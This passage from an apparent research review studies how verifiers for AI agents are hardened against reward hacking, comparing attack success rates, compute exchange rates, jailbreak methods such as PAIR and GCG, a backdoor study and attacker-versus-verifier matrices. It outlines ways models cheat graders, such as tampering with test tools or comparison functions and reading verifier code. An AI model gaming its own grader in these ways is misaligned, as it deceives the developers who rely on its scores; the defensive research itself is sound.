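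- **No hints:** The attacker knows the task and is told to earn the reward without doing it.
- **Documented exploits:** The attacker also gets all eight published exploits from the earlier study, but can't read the verifier.
- **Verifier-aware:** The attacker can read the verifier's code and the list of files it receives, but gets no exploits as hints.

The table gives the attack success rate per attempt before and after hardening. The "before" figures are for the original tasks, without a separate grading sandbox.

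| Attacker | No hints | Documented exploits | Verifier-aware | Honest attempts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 43.5% → 7.8% | 88.2% → 2.3% | 82.4% → 49.3% | 90.5% → 92.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.9% → 12.1% | 95.4% → 5.2% | 99.3% → 63.1% | 93.1% → 91.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% → 8.2% | 23.2% → 1.0% | 83.3% → 40.2% | 80.7% → 79.1% |

Every attacker did worse in every condition, and honest solving stayed within about two points of its original level. This is good evidence that a weaker model can make a verifier more resistant to stronger ones, at least for the ability gaps between these models. However, Opus 5 still cheated successfully on 71.6% of tasks in at least one of three verifier-aware attempts. GPT-5.6-Sol also judged which attacks were real, including its own, so its row is less certain than the other two.

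Hardening worked much better when Luna could read the verifier's code. Opus 5 succeeded in 63.1% of verifier-aware attempts against verifiers hardened with that access, and in 91.2% against those hardened without it. When Opus 5 attacked without hints, its success rates were 12.1% and 25.8%, respectively. Access to the code therefore also helped Luna find flaws that a stronger attacker could discover without seeing the code.

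The checks on honest solutions made the verifiers less secure. When the researchers removed all these checks, Opus 5's verifier-aware success fell further, to 57.5%, but the verifiers accepted only 71.2% of its honest attempts.

### Repairing once or repeatedly

Zeng and colleagues also compared the loop with a simpler approach. They attacked the separated verifier up to 45 times per task, collected up to 15 successful attacks, and had the fixer repair it once using all of them. The table shows Opus 5's results per attempt at each stage of the loop and after a single repair, with and without the checks on honest solutions.

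| Verifier | No hints | Documented exploits | Verifier-aware | Honest attempts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Separated, no repairs | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Loop, round 2 | 18.3% | 10.5% | 76.8% | 92.8% |
| Loop, round 5 | 13.1% | 7.2% | 72.9% | 91.8% |
| Loop, round 10 | 12.7% | 7.2% | 67.0% | 91.5% |
| Loop, round 15 | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% | 91.2% |
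| Single repair, checked | 24.5% | 15.4% | 83.3% | 93.8% |
| Single repair, unchecked | 18.6% | 8.8% | 72.5% | 83.0% |

The loop made its largest gains in the first two rounds. After round 5, the success rate of attacks without hints barely changed, but that of verifier-aware attacks fell by almost another 10 points. A tester who looked only at attacks without hints might have concluded that the later rounds were not worth running.

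The loop's advantage comes from attacking the repaired verifier, which can expose flaws that earlier attacks did not need to exploit. In one task, an agent had to fix a fault in an astronomy library. The single repair added better tests, but they relied on a comparison function that an attacker could tamper with. The loop made a similar repair, but the hacker exploited that function, so the loop moved the comparison to safer code. Opus 5's verifier-aware attacks succeeded in all three attempts against the single repair and in none against the loop's final version.

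Zeng and colleagues point out that the loop also used more compute, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of repeated attacks. But two rounds of the loop already outperformed the checked single repair in all three conditions, which suggests extra compute isn't the whole explanation.

### When known exploits make a verifier look safe

After hardening, as with separation alone, testing with documented exploits badly understates what an informed attacker can do. Opus 5 succeeded in 5.2% of attempts with those exploits and in 63.1% with access to the verifier's code.

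The eight exploits on the list are in effect one attack family, because they all tamper with the tools or environment that a test script relies on. Separation, which moves the grading elsewhere, blocks most of them at once. It cut Opus 5's success rate with the list from 95.4% to 18.3% before the loop had repaired anything. Without separation, the rate was still 82.0% at the end of the loop. Separation does much less about weak checks, which an attacker who can read the code can look for directly.

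The attack family on the list also differs from the attacks agents mostly find on their own. The closest category in the collection by Bercovich and colleagues is replacing or altering system tools, which made up 12% of attacks. Work that passed the tests without real logic was about five times as common.

The gap was even wider on KernelBench, where Zeng and colleagues used GPT-5.6-Terra to harden 53 tasks. Without the verifier's code, Opus 5 failed in every attempt, with or without hints. With the code, it succeeded in 81.1% of attempts and on 88.7% of tasks. The hints for this benchmark summarised exploits from the team's own preliminary hardening runs, so those exploits may already have come up during hardening. Zhong and colleagues had also reported 0% on KernelBench, but they used a different verifier, and none of their outside attackers could read it. The 81.1% therefore doesn't apply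 to their verifier, but the result shows that a verifier can stop every attack in the two easier conditions and still have flaws in most tasks.

A reasonable argument for the lower figures is that an agent normally can't read the verifier that scores it. Zhong and colleagues assume that an agent sees only the task and its working environment during evaluation or training. They give the in-loop hacker the verifier's code to help it find flaws, not because they expect real attackers to have it. If they are right about deployment, 12.1% is closer to the real risk from Opus 5 than 63.1%.

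The higher figure still matters, as one of the paper's examples shows. On two occasions, in-loop hackers that could read the verifier found a way to inflate the reported speed-up on a KernelBench task, while none of 49 attempts without access found it. But an attacker could have worked out the exploit just from knowing that the score compares two running times, so a more capable model, or the same model with more attempts, might find it without the code.

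The reply is also weaker for training than for a one-off evaluation, because a model in reinforcement learning can learn over thousands of attempts what the verifier accepts. The attackers in these tests had three attempts per task and no such training. The verifier is also not always hidden. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, notes that SWE-bench, a widely used test of coding agents, puts test files in a workspace the agent can read.

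For an agent that gets only a few attempts and can't see the verifier, the rate without hints is the best of the three estimates. The verifier-aware rate better indicates how many flaws remain for a later model or a longer training run to find, so reports should give both.

### Conflicting counts of hackable tasks

Zhong and colleagues report that agents can cheat on 13 of 89 Terminal Bench 2.0 tasks (15%), while Zeng and colleagues report 47 (53%). Both describe an audit with the same three models and the same 3,632 successful attacks, so new attacks are unlikely to explain the difference.

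The totals in the two papers also differ, partly because Zhong and colleagues counted some tasks twice when they appeared in more than one benchmark. Bercovich and colleagues list 108 such duplicates, and removing them from the 1,968 tasks Zhong and colleagues audited gives the 1,860 in the later paper. Both papers count 238 hackable tasks in SETA, a large collection of automatically generated tasks. The difference in the number of hackable tasks comes entirely from Terminal Bench and related benchmarks, where the count rises from 85 to 171. Neither paper explains this increase.

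The lower figure has more support. Bercovich and colleagues, who released the attacks as a dataset, count 14 of the 89 tasks. They identified 395 candidates across all the benchmarks, then attacked those again and confirmed 331. The later paper's total of 409 exceeds even the 395 candidates, so skipping the confirmation can't fully explain it.

Even so, 13 or 14 probably underestimates how many tasks have a flaw. The audit found 28 of Zhong and colleagues' 77 test tasks hackable (36%), but when Gemini 3.1 Pro attacked the original versions three times each without hints, it succeeded on 46.8% by the judging model's count. The counts of 13, 14 and 47 all describe version 2.0. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) reports that version 2.1 revises 28 of the 89 tasks after a community review.

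### Hardening the environment by design

Thaman measured how often agents cheat when nobody tells them to. The Reward Hacking Benchmark gives them multi-step jobs, such as cleaning data or searching logs, that they can complete honestly but that also offer shortcuts. Its standard environment follows common practice, with grading scripts and other useful files within the agent's reach. Thaman ran 13 models in this environment and tested four protective measures, separately and together:

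| Protection | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Randomised file names or codes in intermediate outputs | 5.2% |
| Checks on each step of the work | 4.4% |
| Access only to the files the task requires | 4.1% |
| Grading outside the agent's environment, with strict formats | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

Task success barely fell, from 83.2% without the measures to 82.8% with all four. If each measure had removed the same proportion of exploits regardless of the others, about 1.3% would have remained. The actual figure was lower, so the measures seem to complement each other rather than block the same exploits. They also required no attacking model, so it makes sense for a developer to apply them before running a loop.

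The 0.8% isn't comparable with the results of Zeng and colleagues, because Thaman's agents weren't trying to break the verifier. The exploit rate also rose for all 13 models when the tasks were made harder but the opportunities to cheat stayed the same. It went from 0% to 1.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 13.9% to 22.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. A low exploit rate can therefore be partly due to easy tasks. Thaman also treats the reported rates as lower bounds, since the automatic rules that detect exploits in the logs may miss new kinds.

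## Attacker compute against defender compute

Zeng and colleagues gave each attacker three attempts per task. A success rate measured at one fixed limit doesn't show what an attacker with slightly more attempts or compute could do. Suppose two proof graders each accept a wrong proof on 2% of problems after an attacker has trained for 10 GPU-hours (hours of computation on one graphics processor). After 15 GPU-hours, the rate against the first grader is 60%, while the rate against the second is still only 3% after 1,000 GPU-hours. A tester who stopped at 10 GPU-hours would call the two graders equally robust.

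A large attack budget can also hide differences between models. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) describes one model that writes a defamatory article on the first attempt and another that does so only on the tenth. If the tester allows ten attempts, both models have an attack success rate of 100%.

Attack cost, the least compute that reaches a stated success rate, avoids both problems. If the stated rate is 50%, the first grader's attack cost is at most 15 GPU-hours, and the second's may be well over 1,000. An attack on the first grader that needs less compute may exist. Tseng and colleagues, who define a similar measure for Go programs, point out that testers can find only an upper bound because nobody can try every way of training an attacker.

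### The exchange rate

The exchange rate is the percentage rise in attack cost for each 1% rise in defence spending. Percentages compound, so for large changes it is better to use logarithms. If defence spending rises from D1 to D2 and attack cost rises from A1 to A2, then

> exchange rate = log(A2 / A1) / log(D2 / D1)

This is the number of times the attack cost doubles whenever defence spending doubles.

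Suppose a developer doubles the compute used for hardening from 100 to 200 GPU-hours, and the compute needed for a successful attack rises from 10 to 40 GPU-hours. Attack compute has doubled twice for one doubling of hardening compute, so the exchange rate is 2 and the defender gains. An attacker who also doubles their compute, from 10 to 20 GPU-hours, now has only half of what the attack needs.

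If doubling the developer's compute raises the compute needed for an attack only from 10 to 14 GPU-hours, the exchange rate is about 0.5. The attacker gains, because doubling their own budget to 20 GPU-hours gives them more than enough. At this rate, the developer would have to use about 17 times the original compute to raise the attacker's requirement to 40 GPU-hours. At an exchange rate of 1, neither side gains when both double their compute.

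The exchange rate doesn't show which side uses more compute. In the first case, hardening takes 200 GPU-hours and an attack only 40. If the rate stayed at 2, the two would become equal at 1,000 GPU-hours each. But the defender may not need to reach that point. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that a defender should aim to make an attack cost more than a successful break is worth to the attacker. That threshold doesn't depend on how much the defender spends.

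### What counts as spending

Ehghaghi and colleagues compare different kinds of attack by counting floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computation. Running a language model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and training takes about six. Unlike hours or dollars, this count doesn't depend on the hardware, but the tester still has to decide which computations to include.

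In the nine-round Go defence, the ratio of attacker to defender compute depends heavily on what is counted. The attack phases took 18 times as much compute as retraining the defender, but the final attacker's total was only about a quarter of the defender's. Tseng and colleagues put the defender's total at 28,296 GPU-days, of which 21,681 went into the original network. The other 6,615 include the in-loop attackers and the original cyclic attacker they started from. The final attacker's total of 7,337 GPU-days includes every attacker before it, and subtracting those leaves about 1,000 for its own last phase.

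The table gives the attacker's compute as a percentage of the defender's under each way of counting:

| Attacker's compute | Defender's total (28,296) | Everything after the original network (6,615) | Retraining the defender only (282) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attackers in the line (7,337) | 26% | 111% | 2,602% |
| Last attack phase only (about 1,000) | 4% | 15% | 356% |

Whether to include the defender's original training compute depends on the question. A developer deciding whether to harden an already trained verifier should leave it out, because hardening doesn't change it. Including it can even change which side appears to gain. In the second invented case, hardening compute rose from 100 to 200 GPU-hours and attack compute rose from 10 to 14, giving an exchange rate of 0.5. If the original training took 1,000 GPU-hours and is included, the defender's total rose only from 1,100 to 1,200,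 and the exchange rate becomes 3.9. The defender then appears to be winning easily, even though the attack takes the same amount of compute in both calculations.

A similar question is whether to count the compute used to train the attacker's starting model. It counts in full if the attacker has to build the model, but not if anyone can download it. A report can give both figures. For example, the cyclic attacker that beat the May 2024 Go network took 293 GPU-days of new training, or 3,671 including its starting model.

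The compute needed to discover an attack includes failed runs, but the compute needed to repeat it does not. If a training run takes 10 GPU-hours and finds a break one time in four, an attacker uses 40 GPU-hours on average to find the first break. Someone who copies the published result may need almost no compute. Luck and training settings can also greatly change how much compute an attacker needs. One of the Go attackers trained for 1,098 GPU-days against the December 2023 network and won 27% of games when that network had 65,536 visits per move. The attacker that took 293 GPU-days started from the same model and trained against the later network, but won 35% of games against the December network under the same conditions. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the first attacker had a slow training schedule and happened to find a narrow attack that was hard to improve.

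The last choice is between one-off and per-attack compute. Suppose a sneaky prover takes 1,000 GPU-hours to train and then 0.2 GPU-hours for each wrong proof the verifier accepts. A search method that needs no training takes 2 GPU-hours per accepted wrong proof. The search uses less compute until the attacker wants more than about 550 such proofs, after which the trained prover uses less. A developer who will use the verifier as a training reward should therefore give particular attention to the trained prover, because the model in training makes a very large number of attempts.

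### Doubling attack and defence on text classifiers

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, measured attack and defence compute together. They turned language models into classifiers for tasks such as detecting spam or checking whether two passwords match. The Pythia classifiers ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and the Qwen2.5 classifiers from 0.5 to 14 billion. The attacker could add a few tokens to each input, usually at the end. An attack succeeded if it turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, so the success rates combine false acceptances with false rejections.

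Without adversarial training, larger classifiers weren't reliably harder to fool. On film reviews, the main attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million, and on a task that compared the lengths of two words, size made no difference.

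More attack compute raised the success rate smoothly. Howe and colleagues fitted straight lines to the logarithm of the odds of success (the success rate divided by the failure rate) against the logarithm of the attack compute. If κ is the attack compute, p the success rate, a the slope and b a constant, this means

> p / (1 − p) = 10^b × κ^a

At low success rates, p therefore grows roughly as κ^a. Going from a reassuring 2% to a serious break at 50% multiplies the odds by 49, which takes 49 times the compute if the slope is 1, but only 7 times if it is 2. Not every attack improves this smoothly; the original Go attacker improved suddenly.

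To harden the classifiers, the researchers attacked 200 training examples in each round, added the results to a pool, and retrained the classifier on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and the ordinary data. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds. They then plotted the compute an attacker needed for a 2% success rate against the compute used for adversarial training, on logarithmic axes. The slope of this line, the exchange rate, was below 1 for every model size, so the attacker gained if both sides doubled their compute. The slope was even less favourable to the defender when the attacker used a method or a position in the text that the classifier hadn't trained on.

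But larger models took more compute to attack for the same amount of defence compute. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continues, attacking a large enough model will eventually take more compute than defending it. This is an extrapolation from fairly small classifiers and a few attacks. Their comparison also sets the compute used to harden a model once against the compute used to attack a single input, so an attacker who needs a thousand successful inputs would use much more than the plotted figure. They also note that a more efficient way of finding training examples could improve the ratio of attack compute to defence compute in the defender's favour.

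### How defence spending grows with model size

In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) used the public data from these experiments to ask how much hardening a larger model needs to reach a fixed level of robustness. Canale registered the analysis plan before looking at the results, which prevented choosing the most favourable target afterwards. Because the analysis uses the same data, it doesn't independently confirm the earlier results.

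To meet the target, hardening had to bring the attack success rate to 10% or less and keep it there at the next checkpoint tested, with accuracy on ordinary inputs within 2 percentage points of its starting value. On the spam task, with eight Pythia models of up to 2.6 billion parameters, the compute needed for hardening grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78). A model ten times as large needed about four times as much compute for hardening, while its original training took ten times as much. Hardening took about 0.3% of the original training compute for the smallest model and 0.03% for the largest.

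The exponent may be too low because the training schedule changed with model size. The smallest model trained for 60 rounds and the largest for 5, and the attacks used in training grew stronger over those rounds. The small models therefore took longer to reach the strong attacks, which probably raised their measured compute. Canale also fitted only the four smallest models, which shared one schedule, but the resulting exponent was too uncertain to show whether the original is too low (0.25, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87).

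The exponent also describes only the defender's compute. Every model faced 128 steps of the same attack, and each step takes more compute against a larger model. The result doesn't measure how much more compute an attacker would need if the defender's compute rose further, so it doesn't contradict the exchange rates below 1.

Some of the classifiers had trained only against a much weaker attack, which adds random tokens until it succeeds. None of them reduced the stronger attack's success rate to the 10% target, at any size or on any of the four tasks. The lowest rates were 15% to 35%. The compute needed to reach 10% with this kind of training is therefore unknown, and possibly no amount would be enough. A developer who tested these classifiers only with random tokens could have seen steady progress.

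In a second study, Canale planted a backdoor in five Qwen2.5 models, so that a trigger phrase made each model produce a fixed reply. Safety training with 128 to 256 examples was enough to remove the backdoor when it included the trigger, but the backdoor survived in four of the five models when it didn't. More defender compute can therefore have very little effect if none of the training covers the flaw.

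### When cost rises but success barely changes

Ehghaghi and colleagues measured the compute needed to attack chatbots instead of classifiers. They tried each of 200 harmful requests up to ten times and recorded the average compute used by the time half the requests had succeeded. They tested three attacks. The first put the request into ready-made templates, such as role-play. The second, PAIR, used another language model to rewrite the request after each refusal. The third, GCG, used the target's gradient to choose a string of tokens to add to the request.

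The table compares three sizes of Qwen2.5. Costs are in trillions of operations, and the success rate after ten steps is in brackets.

| Attack | 0.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 8.2 (99%) | 13.4 (98%) | 22.8 (94%) |
| PAIR | 15.5 (99%) | 33.9 (97%) | 38.9 (97%) |
| GCG | 20.0 (99%) | 173.7 (81%) | 399.7 (73%) |

For templates and PAIR, the compute needed for an attack rose by a factor of about 2.5 to 2.8, while the success rate hardly changed. For GCG, the compute rose twentyfold and the success rate fell. Nearly all the compute in a GCG step goes into running the target, so a target about 15 times as large makes each step take about 15 times as much compute. The rest of the increase comes from needing about a third more steps. An attacker who doesn't pay for the target's compute would therefore hardly be affected by the increase.

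The absolute figures are less certain than the comparison. The formula in *Risk Under Pressure* includes in the attacker's compute an 8-billion-parameter judging model that reads about 2,000 tokens per step. The judge alone would take about 32 trillion operations per step, more than the 8.2 trillion reported for the entire template attack on the smallest model. The published figures apparently leave the judge out or count it differently.

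Safety training also affected the three attacks differently. Attacking a safety-trained version of Qwen3-4B took more compute than attacking the original, rising from 31.3 to 44.8 for PAIR and from 21.2 to 24.5 for templates. GCG didn't reach 50% success against the original model within ten steps, but it did against the safety-trained one, using 189.0. An attacker can choose the method that needs the least compute, so the relevant figure is the lowest of the three. That figure rose by 16%, compared with 43% for PAIR. The easiest target also matters, since the compute needed to attack this model varied about fivefold between categories of harmful request.

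Ten steps is few for GCG, which attackers often run for hundreds. The researchers also didn't adapt any of the attacks to the models' defences. The compute figures are upper bounds for these three methods, and an adaptive attack could well need less.

### Spending more on each verdict

A developer can also spend more compute on each of the verifier's decisions, usually by letting it reason for longer. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, 2025) found that this made several open reasoning models more robust, as earlier work had found for large proprietary ones. But when attackers could see the intermediate reasoning, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust. A proof grader that returns its full reasoning to the prover could have this problem. Wu, Xiang and colleagues add that hiding the reasoning may not be enough, because some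 attacks extract it and others exploit the tools a model uses while reasoning.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. On this view, adversarial training makes extra reasoning more effective, and models that are already robust gain the most from it. Less robust models also gained when the researchers limited the attack to smaller changes. If the hypothesis holds for verifiers, longer reasoning would be useful alongside hardening but would not replace it well.

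The Go experiments illustrate the accounting problem. When Tseng and colleagues raised a hardened program's search from 256 to 1,024 visits per move, one attacker needed slightly more than four times the training compute to beat it. The exchange rate for search was therefore just above 1, but most of the extra compute went to playing training games against a slower opponent. The defended programs also needed more additional search to overcome their strongest attackers than to overcome copies of themselves with a fixed amount of search. Search was therefore an inefficient way to correct the mistakes these attackers exploited.

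Hardening uses compute once, whereas doubling the length of the reasoning doubles the compute used for every verdict, including those on honest work. If the developer runs the verifier and the attacker only sends it queries, the developer also supplies the compute for the extra reasoning during attacks.

### Plotting attack cost across hardening rounds

To test whether hardening increases the compute an attack needs, the tester keeps a frozen copy of the verifier from every round and attacks each one. The stated success rate, the false rejection rate, the attacker's starting models and the number of seeds should be the same for every copy. In a plot of the results, the vertical axis shows attack compute and the horizontal axis shows cumulative hardening compute, both on logarithmic scales, so the slope between two rounds is the exchange rate. The round number is a poor horizontal axis because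 a later round may use ten times as much compute as an early one. The rising step counts from the prover-verifier games are an early version of this plot, with training steps on the vertical axis and rounds on the horizontal axis.

Infrequent measurements and failed attacks can both distort the line. If the tester measures success only every 1,000 steps, the compute needed to reach the stated rate lies somewhere between the last measurement below that rate and the first one above it, so the plot should show that range. Canale treats defence compute this way. If an attack uses up its budget without reaching the stated rate, the plot should show an arrow pointing upwards from the budget limit. Leaving out these runs would remove the strongest versions of the verifier from the plot, and showing them as ordinary points at the limit would make the line level off artificially.

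The tester should draw a separate line for each attack algorithm and judge the verifier by the lowest line. Ehghaghi and colleagues provide data for a similar plot with Tulu 3, an open chatbot with 8 billion parameters whose developers released a version after each stage of training. The data show that the compute needed for an attack can fall as well as rise between stages, although these stages aren't rounds of hardening. The figures are again in trillions of operations for 50% success.

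| Training stage | Templates | PAIR | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.2 | 11.2 | 59.3 |
| Training on example replies | 52.4 | Not reached | Not reached |
| Training on preferences between replies | 40.9 | 79.9 | 521.2 |
| Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards | 25.7 | 72.4 | 503.6 |

The minimum compute needed for an attack rose more than fivefold after the first stage of training, then fell by half over the next two stages. A developer who measured it only after the first stage would have greatly overestimated the compute needed to attack the finished chatbot. A hardened verifier could lose protection in the same way during later training for another purpose, so the plot should continue until the verifier stops changing.

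A steadily rising line is still a poor basis for a forecast, because it describes the verifier and the attack algorithm together. In this invented example, the tester has only attack A during the first four rounds. Someone then develops attack B, and the tester runs it against all the saved versions:

| Cumulative spending on hardening | Cost of attack A | Cost of attack B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 GPU-hours | 10 GPU-hours | 6 GPU-hours |
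| 200 | 20 | 7 |
| 400 | 40 | 8 |
| 800 | 80 | 9 |

For attack A, the exchange rate is 1, and the predicted compute for a break after 1,600 GPU-hours of hardening is 160 GPU-hours. For attack B, the rate is about 0.2, and the predicted compute is about 10 GPU-hours. Hardening has greatly increased the compute needed to break the verifier with attack A but has barely changed it for attack B.

A better algorithm needn't change the slope. If attack B had needed a tenth of attack A's compute in every round, the exchange rate would still be 1, and the developer could make up the loss with more hardening, though that would take ten times the compute. The tester can tell whether a new attack changes the slope only by running it against the old versions of the verifier as well as the latest one, which is a good reason to keep the old versions.

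## Telling a stronger verifier from a weaker adversary

A tester who keeps every version of the verifier should also keep every version of the attacker. In a hardening loop, attacker a1 attacks verifier v1, the developers produce v2, and attacker a2 then attacks v2. Suppose a1 succeeds in 60% of attempts against v1, and a2 in 20% of attempts against v2. Both the verifier and the attacker changed, so the 40-percentage-point drop could come from a better verifier, a worse attacker or both.

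Let S(a, v) again be the success rate of attacker a against verifier v, and let E(v) be the verifier's exploitability, the highest rate that any allowed attacker could reach. Then

> S(a, v) = E(v) − g

where g is the attacker's shortfall, the amount by which it does worse than the best possible attacker. Developers want to know whether E has fallen. The loop records only S, which also falls when g grows.

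Timbers and colleagues probably saw the shortfall grow when they trained attackers against checkpoints of an AlphaZero-style chess agent. The attack worked against the checkpoint from 50,000 training batches but failed against those from 100,000 or more. The team attributes the failures to a lack of feedback, because the attacker began with random weights and never won a game it could learn from, though the later checkpoints may also have been harder to beat. Three runs gave similar results, so repeating the attack with new seeds would only have made the later checkpoints look more convincingly robust.

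Researchers who evolve competing programs have known about this problem since the 1990s and call it the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who must keep running to stay in place. Two populations can both improve for many generations while their success rates against each other stay level. Cliff and Miller (1995) therefore proposed testing the best individual of each generation against opponents from earlier generations.

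### Why an attacker gets weaker

An attacker can get stuck in a local optimum, where no small change improves its attack but a very different attack would do better. The atari attacker in the Go experiments may have got stuck this way. When its progress levelled off, its play still resembled that of the early checkpoint it had started from. Tseng and colleagues take this as a sign that an attacker's starting point strongly affects what it finds.

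Loss of variety is a related cause. Reinforcement learning concentrates an attacker's attempts on whatever works best at the time, and the attacker may forget attacks that would be useful again later. The Go attackers were at particular risk because all of each round's games dropped out of their training data during the next round. The defenders' training data still included games from every earlier round.

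The attacker may also get too few training steps, because a budget that is ample in round 1 can be too small in round 5, when the easy exploits are gone. If the task suddenly gets harder, more steps may not help. When the fourth Go attacker's training moved from an unfinished version of the defender to the finished one at 64 search visits per move, the attacker won only 3% of its games and showed no sign of improving. It made better progress once the researchers cut the finished defender's search to 4 visits and then raised it gradually.

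An attacker that shares its weights with a helpful role may also get worse, which is why Kirchner and colleagues trained sneaky-only provers. Their prover restarts from the same weights in every round, so damage can't accumulate across rounds. But if a better verifier takes more steps to fool, the two roles have more time to interfere with each other within a round.

Many training methods also penalise a model for moving away from its starting point. Kirchner and colleagues subtract a small penalty from the prover's reward. The penalty grows with the KL divergence, a measure of how much the model's output probabilities differ from the starting model's. If the penalty were 0.05 per unit of divergence, an exploit that raises the verifier's score by 2 but requires a divergence of 50 would lose 2.5, so the attacker would do better without it. If hardening first removes the exploits closest to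 the starting model's normal writing, a constant penalty will restrict the attacker more in later rounds.

A change of settings can also look like a weaker attacker. During the fourth round of the Go experiment, the researchers switched on a different rule for choosing moves. The attacker's win rate in training fell, presumably because the rule made the defender play better. Someone comparing training logs across rounds could easily have credited the drop to the defender's training.

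### Testing every attacker against every verifier

The tester can save the attacker and the verifier after each round and measure S(a, v) for every pair, with every verifier set to reject the same share of correct work. Ten rounds give 100 pairs instead of 10, but the extra measurements require no training. If the attackers don't query the verifier as they work, the tester can generate each attacker's outputs once and run every verifier on them.

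Here is an invented matrix for the two rounds above:

| | Attacker a1 | Attacker a2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier v1 | 60% | 40% |
| Verifier v2 | 5% | 20% |

The attacker is the same throughout a column, so any change down the column is due to the verifier. Each row compares different attackers against the same verifier. The diagonal from top left to bottom right contains the loop's own results, 60% and 20%, which aren't comparable because both the attacker and the verifier change between them.

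Entries below the diagonal show newer verifiers against older attackers, including the ones they trained on, and entries above it show older verifiers against newer attackers. If an attacker has stalled, its entry on the diagonal is low, but a later attacker has a high entry in the same row. If a verifier has forgotten an old attack, its row has a high entry well below the diagonal.

Cliff and Miller's method fills in only the pairings with earlier opponents. The later master tournament tests each generation's best individual against the best opponents from every generation. *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* (2011) criticizes the tournament's scoring for counting how many opponents each strategy defeats but not which ones. A strategy that defeats 499 of 500 opponents ranks above one that defeats 498, even if the second beats the first in a direct match. For the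 same reason, a tester should publish the whole matrix and not just the number of attackers each verifier withstood.

Simione and Nolfi (2019) distinguish three kinds of progress: local (against current opponents), historical (against past ones) and global (against new ones). In a hardening loop, the diagonal of the matrix is the usual evidence for local progress, and the entries below it are evidence for historical progress. No part of the matrix shows global progress, because every attacker in it comes from the loop. Simione and Nolfi report that experiments with competing populations had shown no long-term global progress, and that most ended in cycles, with populations abandoning and rediscovering similar strategies.

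### Splitting a fall into two parts

The matrix makes it possible to divide the fall from 60% to 20% between the verifier and the attacker. One way is to change the verifier first and then the attacker:

> fall = [S(a1, v1) − S(a1, v2)] + [S(a1, v2) − S(a2, v2)]

Only the verifier changes in the first bracket, and only the attacker in the second. The two middle terms cancel, leaving the total fall. Changing the attacker first is equally valid:

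> fall = [S(a1, v1) − S(a2, v1)] + [S(a2, v1) − S(a2, v2)]

Here the first bracket is the attacker's part and the second is the verifier's. The two orders give very different answers:

| Attacker used to compare the verifiers | Due to the verifier | Due to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | 60 − 5 = 55 points | 5 − 20 = −15 points |
| a2 | 40 − 20 = 20 points | 60 − 40 = 20 points |
| Average | 37.5 points | 2.5 points |

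With a2 fixed, the change of verifier accounts for 20 of the 40 points. With a1 fixed, it accounts for 55, and the change of attacker accounts for −15 because a2 does 15 points better than a1 against v2.

The figure for a1 is inflated because v2 trained on a1's attacks. A verifier that had only memorised those attacks would also score well on this comparison. The figure for a2 may be too low, because a2 trained against v2 and may have learned its particular weaknesses. But if a2 started from a1, it may still use some of the old attacks, which would raise the figure.

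The average gives both comparisons equal weight. It also makes the attacker look almost unchanged, when it got 20 points worse against v1 and 15 points better against v2. It is better to publish all four success rates, but a tester who can give only one figure for the verifier's improvement should choose the 20 points measured against a2, because v2 has never trained on a2.

The gap between the two estimates, 55 − 20 = 35 points, measures how much more the hardening helped against the attacker used in training than against the next one. If the gap were zero, the order of the split wouldn't matter. A large gap may mean the verifier learned the attacks rather than how to tell right answers from wrong ones.

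### The matrix from nine rounds of Go

Tseng and colleagues played every attacker from their nine-round defence against every defender, at several levels of search. With at least 16 visits per move, defenders usually beat the attacker they had trained on and all earlier ones. Attackers did well against older defenders, winning much more often than they did against newer ones. Neither side, therefore, seems to have gone through cycles of forgetting and rediscovery.

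Results were less regular on the diagonal, where each attacker played its own defender. The attackers from rounds 5, 6 and 8 did poorly there at 16 visits or more. Their defenders looked especially robust until the round 9 attacker beat them all, even at 4,096 visits.

The training records suggest why the three attackers did badly. The table shows how much compute each attacker used and the most search its own round's defender used against it during training.

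| Round | Attacker's training (GPU-days) | Defender's highest visits per move in that training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 1,005 | 512 |

The attackers in rounds 6 and 8 had fairly short training runs of about 230 million steps and never faced a defender with more than 16 visits. They might have improved with more time, as the round 7 attacker did. The researchers had planned to stop that run after 200 million steps, but the attacker began to improve faster at 190 million, so they let it continue to 372 million. A short run can't explain the slow progress in round 5, however, because that attacker used 862 GPU-days.

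Tseng and colleagues suspect that the three attackers got stuck refining the first attack that worked reasonably well, but they also consider that the defenders in those rounds may have taken longer to beat. The matrix can't show which explanation is right, because it shows that an attack on each of these defenders exists, but not how much training a new attacker would need to find one. The round 9 attacker was also not new to these defenders, since it descended from the attackers that had trained against them.

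The researchers also tested the defenders against an attacker from outside the loop, a cyclic attacker that had trained against KataGo's December 2023 network. The defenders got steadily better against it up to round 4 and then stopped improving. This fits the view that their apparent strength in rounds 5, 6 and 8 came from weak attackers. But the outside attacker also used a cyclic attack, so the defenders could have improved against other attacks without this test showing it.

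### Attackers from outside the loop

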